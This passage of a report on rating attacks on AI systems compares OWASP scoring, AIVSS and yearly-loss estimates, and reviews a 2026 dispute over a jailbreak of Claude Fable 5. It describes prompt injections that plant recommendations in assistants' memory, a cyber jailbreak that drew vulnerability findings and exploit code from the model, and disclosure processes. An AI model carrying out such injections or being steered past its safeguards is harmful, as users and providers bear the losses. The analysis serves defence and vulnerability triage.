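| Reputation damage | Minimal 1; loss of major accounts 4; loss of goodwill 5; brand damage 9 | 5 |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation 2; clear violation 5; high-profile violation 7 | 2 |
| Privacy violation | One individual 3; hundreds of people 5; thousands 7; millions 9 | 3 |
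| Average | | 2.75 |

OWASP has no option for an attack that discloses nobody's data, so the privacy score is too high for a planted recommendation. A reviewer who knows little about the business can instead use technical impact, which is the average of four scores for loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (the ability to trace the attacker). Technical impact would also be low in case A, since the planted note names the company that benefits, which helps trace the attacker.

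An average below 3 is low, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. OWASP then combines the two bands in a grid.

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

Case A has high likelihood and low impact, so it rates Medium. That is sensible for a typical planted recommendation, but the method doesn't count users' losses. If the note promoted a useless heart medicine, the effect on the company's finances might be the same, so the attack might still rate Medium.

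OWASP encourages organisations to add their own factors, and gives loss of human life as an example for military software. A reviewer could add a factor for harm to users and score the heart medicine 9. The average impact then rises only to 4, which is medium, because the score that matters is averaged with four low ones. The overall rating becomes High. OWASP also lets testers rate risks informally, by looking for the factors that drive the result instead of doing the arithmetic, and that would work better here.

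Averaging weakens the effect of motive in the same way. Motive is one of eight equally weighted factors, so moving it from the lowest score to the highest changes the likelihood by one point. If no company stood to gain from planting recommendations, case A's likelihood would fall from 7.25 to 6.875, which is still high. An easy, well-known attack that nobody has a reason to carry out can therefore be rated very likely. OWASP lets organisations change the weights, and suggests choosing them by comparing the method's ratings with those of a team of experts. The adjusted method would be more consistent than the experts, but it would reproduce their mistakes.

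The skill factor scores skilled attackers higher than unskilled ones, which makes sense for a hard attack but not for an easy one. Case A scores 1 because marketing staff can do it, although that is a reason to expect it more often. OWASP acknowledges that people have argued about this factor for years, no longer accepts edits to it, and points readers to better-established methods, including one from NIST.

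Reviewers should also treat OWASP's worked example with care, because seven of its 16 scores, such as a 2 for motive, aren't among the listed options. Replacing each with the nearest listed score doesn't change any band, so the example is still useful. It describes a flaw with medium likelihood, high technical impact and low business impact. The flaw's overall rating is High if based on technical impact and Low if based on business impact. OWASP prefers Low because the business suffers little. That preference could hide a serious flaw at an AI provider, whose customers may bear most of the loss.

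### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP is developing a separate system for AI agents, which are assistants that can plan and act through other software. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 of this AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. A reviewer starts with a CVSS 4.0 score for the flaw, then raises it according to what the agent can do.

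Ten features of the agent each score 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, using powerful tools, remembering things between sessions and changing its own instructions or code. The formulas are:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total for the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

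In one of OWASP's worked examples, which resembles case A, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant, and the assistant then gives users inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack does little damage to the system itself. The agent's features total 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. Adding this to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, which is rated High. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, for example by shortening its memory, because the danger comes mostly from what the agent can do.

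The system therefore gives weight to harm from bad advice, which barely affects a CVSS score. But most of the score now comes from the agent and very little from the flaw. In the same agent, a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would get 6.3. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are Critical. After the uplift, they range from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are Critical. Real scores would spread out more, because the examples all assume weak defences, but a team whose findings are nearly all Critical still needs another way to prioritise them.

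OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, although the mitigation factor can lower the final score below it. In one example, the score starts at 8.7 and rises to 9.7, but the factor for strong defences, 0.67, would reduce it to 6.5. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and expects to revise it as organisations report how well their defences work.

AIVSS has no term for incentive, and its threat multiplier partly assumes that attackers have one. The multiplier for a working demonstration is 0.97, almost the same as for a real attack, on the grounds that attacks in plain language need little preparation and that AI can quickly turn a description into a working attack. But easier preparation removes only part of an attack's cost, and many attacks would still be unprofitable. 0.97 is probably too high for a flaw that is easy to demonstrate but hard to profit from.

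OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ranks, so reviewers should not average them across findings or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4, and should go by the severity band instead. The AIVSS formula has the same problem, because it adds and multiplies CVSS scores as if they were amounts. The project is also adapting SSVC, which uses a set of questions to reach a decision, for use alongside the scores.

### The four cases by yearly loss

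A reviewer can avoid the trouble with scores by estimating real quantities and multiplying them:

Yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × chance that nobody stops it × loss each time

Attacker incentive affects the rating through the number of attempts. If a fine makes planted recommendations unprofitable, fewer companies will try them, and the yearly loss will fall without a separate score for motive. The number of attempts also depends on how many attackers have found the technique.

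Every input in the next table is invented. In case A, an attempt is one planted note aimed at one person's assistant, and the $3 is an average that includes people who never act on the advice. An attempt is a crafted e-mail campaign against one company in case B, a major cyberattack planned with a jailbroken model in case C, and one try at getting offensive text from a model in case D.

| Case | Attempts a year | Success | Not stopped | Loss each time | Yearly loss |
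|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted recommendation | 1,000,000 | 20% | 95% | $3 | $570,000 |
| B: leaked office files | 20 | 50% | 60% | $400,000 | $2.4 million |
| C: universal cyber jailbreak | 2 | 5% | 50% | $100 million | $5 million |
| D: offensive or freely available text | 100,000 | 50% | 100% | $0.10 | $5,000 |

Case D comes last by a wide margin, and no reasonable change to a single input would move it above the others. The order of the other three could easily change. If C's chance of success were 1% instead of 5%, its yearly loss would fall to $1 million, below B's. If A's average loss were $30 instead of $3, its total would rise to $5.7 million, above all the others.

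The reviewer can calculate the chance of success at which the ranking changes, instead of defending one estimate. C's yearly loss equals B's when C's chance of success is 2.4%. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the true chance is above or below 2.4%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If experts think it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, C's yearly loss could be between $100,000 and $10 million, and the evidence doesn't settle whether C should rank first or third.

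The table also doesn't specify whose losses count. A company that counted only its own losses might rank case C near the bottom, because most of the victims are outsiders. Anyone who publishes a ranking should state whose losses it includes.

### Yearly loss or worst case

The average yearly loss may not match the loss in any actual year. With the figures above, case C has a 95% chance of causing no loss in a given year and a 5% chance of costing at least $100 million. Case B would succeed between four and eight times in most years, so its losses would usually be fairly close to the average.

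Some reviewers would rank the cases by the worst harm a single successful attack could cause. If they measure that harm by the loss from each success, the ranking never changes.

| Inputs | Order by yearly loss | Order by worst case |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table | C, B, A, D | C, B, A, D |
| C's chance of success falls to 1% | B, C, A, D | C, B, A, D |
| A's average loss rises to $30 | A, C, B, D | C, B, A, D |

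Both methods put the cases in the original order, but they give different gaps between them. Case C is about twice as bad as B by yearly loss and 250 times as bad by worst case. A company that split its budget in proportion to the worst case would spend almost all of it on C.

The argument for rating attacks by their worst case is that some losses are too large to recover from. A company with $50 million in reserve could pay $5 million a year for some time, but a single loss of $100 million would bankrupt it, even if that happened only once in 20 years and so averaged the same $5 million a year. The argument is stronger for deaths, because no later saving makes up for them.

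One argument against rating by worst case is that a worst case has no natural limit. A reviewer can imagine that the e-mail in case B reaches a hospital, or a company about to merge, and raise the loss from $400,000 to $100 million. The ranking then favours findings from more imaginative reviewers. OWASP's advice to use the worst-case option when several are possible makes this more likely. If three independent factors each have a 10% chance of being as bad as the reviewer assumes, the chance that all three are is only 0.1%.

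It works better to combine the two by ranking attacks by yearly loss, then setting a minimum rating for any attack that could cause a loss the victims couldn't recover from. Case C would keep a high rating whether its chance of success was 5% or 1%, while the ratings for A and B would change with the evidence. The minimum should apply only when there is a credible account of how the loss would happen, because otherwise almost any finding could qualify.

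### What is wrong with risk grids

Many organisations use a grid like OWASP's, also called a risk matrix, instead of calculating a yearly loss. In a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox argued that a typical grid can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. It can give the same grade to risks of very different sizes, or a higher grade to the smaller of two risks.

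OWASP's grid can produce such a reversal. A flaw with an impact of 9 and a likelihood of 2.875 rates Medium because its likelihood falls just inside the low band, while a flaw with an impact of 6 and a likelihood of 3 rates High. Multiplying impact by likelihood gives 25.9 for the Medium flaw and 18 for the High one.

Products of scores may not mean anything, so this example measures loss in dollars. Suppose a simpler grid splits probability at 50% and loss at $500,000. A flaw is rated Low if it is below both limits, Medium if it is above only one, and High if it is above both.

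| Flaw | Probability this year | Loss | Expected loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | 70% | $50,000 | $35,000 | Medium |
| In between | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 5% | $700,000 | $35,000 | Medium |

The flaw with the lowest grade has four times the expected loss of either of the others. Cox showed that grids do worst when, as here, frequent risks are minor and severe ones are rare, and concluded that they could then be worse than choosing at random. Attacks on AI systems often follow this pattern. Case A is frequent and minor and case C is rare and severe, so a crude grid is most likely to underrate something in the middle, such as case B.

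People usually defend grids by saying that the data are too poor for anything finer. OWASP tells testers that they don't need great precision and that low, medium or high is generally enough for likelihood. If an estimate could be ten times too high or too low, it matters little that a grid misjudges 25.9 and 18, since nobody could have told the two flaws apart. A grid is also quick to use, and people who would never check a formula can see at a glance how it works.

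The defence justifies using few bands, but not setting their boundaries arbitrarily. Bands also don't remove uncertainty, because if a boundary falls at 3, a reviewer who can't decide between 2.9 and 3.1 will be unsure which grade to give.

A grid does much better if every band covers the same multiple. Suppose each band is ten times the one below, and the reviewer numbers it by its power of ten, so that 1 to 10 is band 0 and 10 to 100 is band 1. The grade is the sum of the two band numbers. For the four cases:

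| Case | Successful attacks a year | Band | Loss each time | Band | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190,000 | 5 | $3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | $400,000 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.05 | −2 | $100 million | 8 | 6 |
| D | 50,000 | 4 | $0.10 | −1 | 3 |

This grid can still rank two attacks in the wrong order if their grades are one apart. Grade 5 covers yearly losses from $100,000 to $10 million, and grade 6 covers $1 million to $100 million, so the two overlap. Grade 7 starts at $10 million, where grade 5 ends, so attacks two grades apart are always in the right order if their inputs are in the right bands. Case D is then certainly below A and B, but B and C are only one grade apart, so their order is uncertain. The invented figures couldn't support a much finer ranking anyway.

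### Counting victims as well as money

A grid can have sides other than harm and likelihood. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre sorts major cyber events into five categories by financial loss and the number of organisations affected. It doesn't need likelihood because it grades events that have already happened.

For example, a cyberattack in August 2025 shut down the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks, and the centre placed it in category 3. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the centre counted over 5,000 affected businesses and estimated the cost at £1.9 billion. That averages at most £380,000 per business, though a carmaker with idle factories must have lost far more than most of its suppliers.

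A total in pounds already reflects the number of victims, so putting victims on their own side of the grid gives them extra weight, which is reasonable when losses spread from one business to another. The UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the carmaker's suppliers, and the Bank of England partly blamed the attack for weaker economic growth. OWASP's business factors, applied to the carmaker alone, would miss most of this wider harm.

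Counting the victims of attacks on AI systems would show how widespread case A is, which the yearly loss doesn't. In the invented figures, case A's planted notes take hold in 190,000 assistants a year, while case B affects six companies. But the count would also make case D stand out, with its 50,000 offensive or useless answers. A reviewer who borrows this kind of grid should count people as victims only if their loss reaches a set minimum, and that minimum should be more than $0.10.

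## Settling disputed ratings and deciding the response

People can rate the same attack very differently, and their disagreement can have serious consequences. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak caused all users of a leading AI model to lose access to it for more than two weeks.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders because of its hacking abilities, but has stronger safeguards meant to make it safe for the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers prompted the model past those safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

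Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to call the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy called Bessent that day and also said that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

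A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user by about 10 p.m.

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes an 18-day standoff, counted from the order to its lifting, so Fable users waited a day longer.

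Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. That did not settle who had been right about the jailbreak.

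### What the two sides disagreed about

Some of the disagreement was about facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says officials had received reports that several other companies had also jailbroken Fable. Both accounts could be true if officials heard more than they told Anthropic.

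The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, while Anthropic's side described a sudden demand without details. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Unlike a severity scale, a dated record of calls and messages could settle that argument.

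The main technical dispute was over capability gain. Anthropic tested weaker models and reported that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. She said the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask. Fortune (2026) reports that the technique amounted to the request "Fix this code".

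Even if the parties had agreed on the facts, they would probably have weighed them differently. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the model had produced. The officials seem to have worried more about what else it could produce, since one told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. If so, it hardly matters that a small model can find the same flaws, because it couldn't do anything more dangerous without its safeguards.

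Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had reached only a "safety margin", meaning probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Anyone with access could test this claim by trying the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

A shared scale would have helped by requiring both sides to name their baseline and run that test. Anthropic published its own draft scale only after the dispute. On that scale, a technique this simple would score high for ease of use and discoverability. Scoring stops only if the gain is exactly zero, so the result would depend almost entirely on whether the gain was zero or slight, which experiments can answer.

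A scale would not have settled how much risk the government should accept, or whether export controls were a suitable tool. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on very shaky legal ground. A scale also could not have restored trust between the two sides, who had already fought over military use of Anthropic's models and over who should have access to Mythos.

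### Do trained raters agree?

A shared scale settles disputes only if different people use it the same way. The best evidence on whether they do comes from ordinary software. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. The table gives their answers to three of the questions in CVSS.

| Question | Flaw | More common answer | Share who chose it |
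|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker work from? | A flaw in Google Chrome | Anywhere on a network | About 70% |
| Where can the attacker work from? | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Only on the victim's computer | About 60% |
| Does another person have to do something? | Harmful code in a link | Yes | 76% |
| Does another person have to do something? | Harmful code stored on a web page | Yes | 58% |
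| Does damage spread beyond the part with the flaw? | Each of five flaws | No | About 60% |

On the last question, known as scope, the raters' agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give. Scope was also one of the two points on which Microsoft's rating of EchoLeak differed from the one in the US government's database.

Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier scores. When 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 individual ratings changed. Years of experience made no difference to how well people scored. Those who consulted the official documentation as they worked did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

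The study probably exaggerates everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called troublesome. Participants also worked alone in the study, whereas 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. But AI findings raise similar questions, and people who disagree about whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction will probably also disagree about whether asking an assistant to summarise the page counts.

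Raters of AI threats agreed much more often in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people from universities and industry scored threats with OWASP's AIVSS after practising on two examples. Two raters' scores fell in the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the original rater's band. The raters answered only the detailed questions, and the researchers worked out the bands from their answers. This prevented raters from adjusting an answer to reach a preferred grade, as one CVSS user in the study by Wunder and colleagues admitted doing.

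High agreement can also come from a scale that gives nearly everything the same grade. If two raters each called 90% of threats Critical at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The researchers therefore also used measures that allow for chance. The simplest measure of this kind is Cohen's kappa:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 92.3% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa would be 0.57, which is respectable but much less impressive than 92.3%. The 82% is invented, but high chance agreement is plausible because AIVSS tends to produce high grades, as OWASP's worked examples showed.

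In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded the strength of AI systems' security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, differed by one level in 11, and differed by more than one level in the remaining case. Most disagreements arose when a document described a safeguard but nothing in the system's files showed that anyone enforced it.

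Better evidence won't help if raters disagree about what counts as harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers on mental health. When they scored severity of harm, the reliability of a single expert's score was only 0.186, where 1 is perfect. Averaging all three raised it to 0.406. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and did so consistently, because they held different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress. Averaging such scores hides the disagreement, so it is more honest to report each rater's score and reasons.

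Using software to grade jailbreaks doesn't eliminate disagreement over ratings. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic graders with human judgements and found that the choice of grader affects the measured result, partly because the graders define success differently. Raters who rely on an automatic grader should say which one they used.

### How to check a rating

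The easiest check is to have two people rate the finding separately and compare their scores for each factor. Neither should see the other's scores before rating, because the second rater will tend to score closer to the first. Comparing only the totals can hide a disagreement, since one rater may score gain high and ease low while the other does the reverse.

If the raters still differ after discussing the evidence, a third rater is better for routine cases, and the higher score is better where underrating could lead to deaths. The higher score is the cautious choice for the severity of an attack, but always taking it inflates ratings. If each rater independently scores a level too high 30% of the time, the higher of the two scores will be too high 51% of the time. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* gave ambiguous cases the lower score, which is the cautious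 choice when rating the strength of a safeguard.

Each score also needs written evidence that a colleague can inspect and a note of what would change the score. At the end of June, the record for the Fable jailbreak might have looked like this.

| Factor | Public evidence | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests | The technique finds a flaw that weaker models can't |
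| Breadth | It worked on several vulnerabilities | It works on other kinds of attack, or on only one codebase |
| Ease of use | An ordinary request to fix code, with one exploit demonstration | A real attack turns out to need many retries or expert help |
| Discoverability | Anthropic described the method publicly on 12 June | Nothing, because the description can't be withdrawn |

The evidence on capability gain came from Anthropic itself, so a reviewer should ask an independent tester to repeat that comparison before spending time on the other scores.

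The baseline has to be equally specific. The claim that "other models can do this" is of little use without the models' names and versions, the date, the prompts and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries is a weak substitute for one that finds it every time.

Reviewers should rate an attack again when a stronger public model is released, the technique is published, the product or its filters change, new evidence shows that the technique works more widely, or the first real attack occurs. The release of a stronger public model usually lowers the rating, while a first real attack raises the estimate of likelihood. Reviewers should keep the old rating and its date beside the new one, with the reason for the change, so that readers can tell whether a score fell because engineers repaired the weakness or because attackers found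 other tools.

### Who should decide

Everyone who might settle a disputed rating has useful information and a reason to lean one way.

| Who | What they know best | What might bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its filters and its logs | Reputation, repair costs, fear of lawsuits |
| Reporter | The technique and how hard it was to find | Payment, credit, other business interests |
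| Industry body | How the technique works on several members' models | Members' shared wish to avoid regulation |
| Government institute | Its own tests and perhaps secret intelligence | Pressure from the government it serves |

A party's role doesn't always reveal its bias. In the Fable case, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the model's withdrawal, though as the reporter it might have been expected to exaggerate. It also had cloud customers to protect.

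The developer usually decides how to rate a disputed attack and how to respond. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, object in AI Frontiers that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models by rules outsiders can't see, and have reasons to grade them low. For example, a written admission of danger might later help someone sue the company. Barton-Cooper says he sent Elon Musk's AI company a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

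Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let reporters appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should sign off on the decision, and the company should include it in published statistics. Confidentiality agreements should cover prompts and harmful outputs, but they should let researchers tell governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

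They also propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and pay the finder. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs to ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

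A clearinghouse would remove the conflict of interest in self-grading but could create other problems. Developers would pay the bounties, so they might gain influence over the grades. The organisation would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal. Limited secrecy works best when a repair is possible. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, in which case the secrecy could end while the technique still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. That may be true of many jailbreaks, but the clearinghouse would need a rule for those that these methods can't block.

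In a CNAS proposal, Ben Hayum calls for two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), to run a permanent process for reproducing reported jailbreaks, testing variations on many companies' models and judging the danger. He would rate four things: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people can obtain the jailbreak, and its "depth", meaning whether it works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out by itself. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's framework has a separate score for depth, though it matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps.

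Such a process would have suited the Fable case, because government testers could have checked Anthropic's comparison before anyone issued an order. But the NSA was not neutral. It had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. Hayum says the process would inform the government's decisions, not make them, but it would also authorise public disclosure, so an agency that wanted to hide a mistake could keep the evidence secret.

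The developer could sensibly make the first rating, because it has the logs and can act fastest. An outside expert should rate the finding again if the reporter objects or if the rating would justify withdrawing a product. The government should decide on compulsory restrictions and publish as much of its reasoning as safety allows. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Its request for such a process is reasonable, even though it had just lost two products and so had an interest in more procedure.

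### From rating to action

A high rating means that something should be done, but it doesn't determine which response to choose. That choice depends on how much harm each response would prevent, how fast it works and how much it burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

Fixing the weakness is best if engineers can do it quickly, as in case B, where they can close the route by which files leave. For case C, the universal jailbreak, a developer may have to restrict access while it trains a better classifier. It could switch off one risky ability or require proof of identity for it, which would harm far fewer users than withdrawing the whole model. Restrictions also have to be workable. The order against Fable applied only to foreign nationals, but it also shut out Americans because the company couldn't tell the two groups apart.

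Warnings help when the recipient can act on them. In case A, users can delete a planted note once they know it is there, so the provider should tell the people affected as well as change the product. A public warning about a jailbreak may attract attackers, and most users can't act on it. The developer can instead alert other developers whose models have the same weakness, and publish the details once there is a fix.

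Payment should depend on the rating at the time of the report, so that a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak doesn't earn less because a rival company released a stronger model a month later. Anthropic's public programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable pays nothing, although anyone can report to it without a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has warned that without reporting channels that pay well, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Case D needs only a record, unless the text targets a real person.

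### A rule for deadlines

Two days before the order against Fable, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set new deadlines for repairing ordinary software in civilian federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a repair and an attack. It bases urgency on four questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
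- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

Federal News Network reports that agencies have three days to repair a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, compared with an earlier average of two to three weeks. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* says the three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet all four. The security company Tenable says the directive sets out 16 combinations of answers, so an agency should look up the combination for each flaw instead of counting criteria.

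Suppose a flaw in a public web server lets an attacker take total control automatically, but nobody is known to have exploited it. The flaw meets three criteria, so under the three-of-four rule the agency has three days to fix it. If the agency disconnects the server from the internet, the flaw meets only two criteria and the deadline is longer. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, confirms that such measures can change the deadline. It gives a range of 3 to 60 days, with the least urgent flaws left until the next major upgrade.

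Five of the 16 combinations meet at least three criteria, but far fewer than five in 16 flaws do. CISA analysed one agency's flaws and found that only 1% needed repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. The rule therefore picks out a small group for immediate attention, which many severity scales fail to do. However, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today.

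### When the weakness is in a model

Three of CISA's four questions work for AI systems with some changes, while the question about control suits only some attacks.

| CISA's question | For prompt injection | For a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Can people reach it? | Can strangers put text where the assistant will read it? | Can anyone use the model, or only approved customers? |
| Have attackers used it? | Check logs and reports from victims | Check logs, because there is no shared catalogue |
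| Can they automate it? | Does one planted text work on many assistants? | Does one prompt work repeatedly without skilled help? |
| How much control do they gain? | What can the assistant read, send or change? | Replace with capability gain |

Someone who jailbreaks a model doesn't take control of the provider's computers, so the answer to the question about control would always be mild. It is better to ask about capability gain, which measures what the attacker can then do elsewhere.

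The Fable jailbreak meets two of this adapted rule's criteria, because anyone could use the model and a plain request is easy to repeat. Nobody had publicly shown that attackers were using the technique, so the deadline depends on capability gain, which Anthropic and the government disputed. Anthropic should have had three days if the officials were right and longer if they were wrong.

Both are far longer than 90 minutes, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a company can switch a model off faster than it can repair one. Separate deadlines for restricting a model and repairing it would make sense. Within hours of confirming a severe jailbreak, the developer could block the known prompts or suspend the risky ability, then take days or weeks to improve the safeguards. Anthropic has promised something similar for the most severe class, where it will start preliminary measures as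 soon as it confirms the severity.

For some urgent flaws, CISA also requires agencies to look for signs that attackers have already got in. A developer can do the same by searching its logs for earlier uses of the jailbreak. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly for this purpose. A search that starts five weeks after the first attack would therefore miss that attack.

It is harder to tell when a repair is finished for a model than for ordinary software, where an agency can check that it has installed the update. Even a classifier that stops 99% of attempts will probably let at least one through if an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. Whether the resulting answers would help an attacker matters more than the percentage, and Anthropic says the rare answers that get past its new classifier aren't detailed enough to do so. A developer should test the repair on new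 variations of the technique and also count the harmless requests it blocks. If people send 10 million harmless coding requests a day, blocking another 0.1% of them interrupts legitimate work 10,000 times.

The developer of an open-weight model can't impose any of these measures on copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. The useful deadline is then for the likely victims, who need to fix their own systems before somebody uses the model against them.
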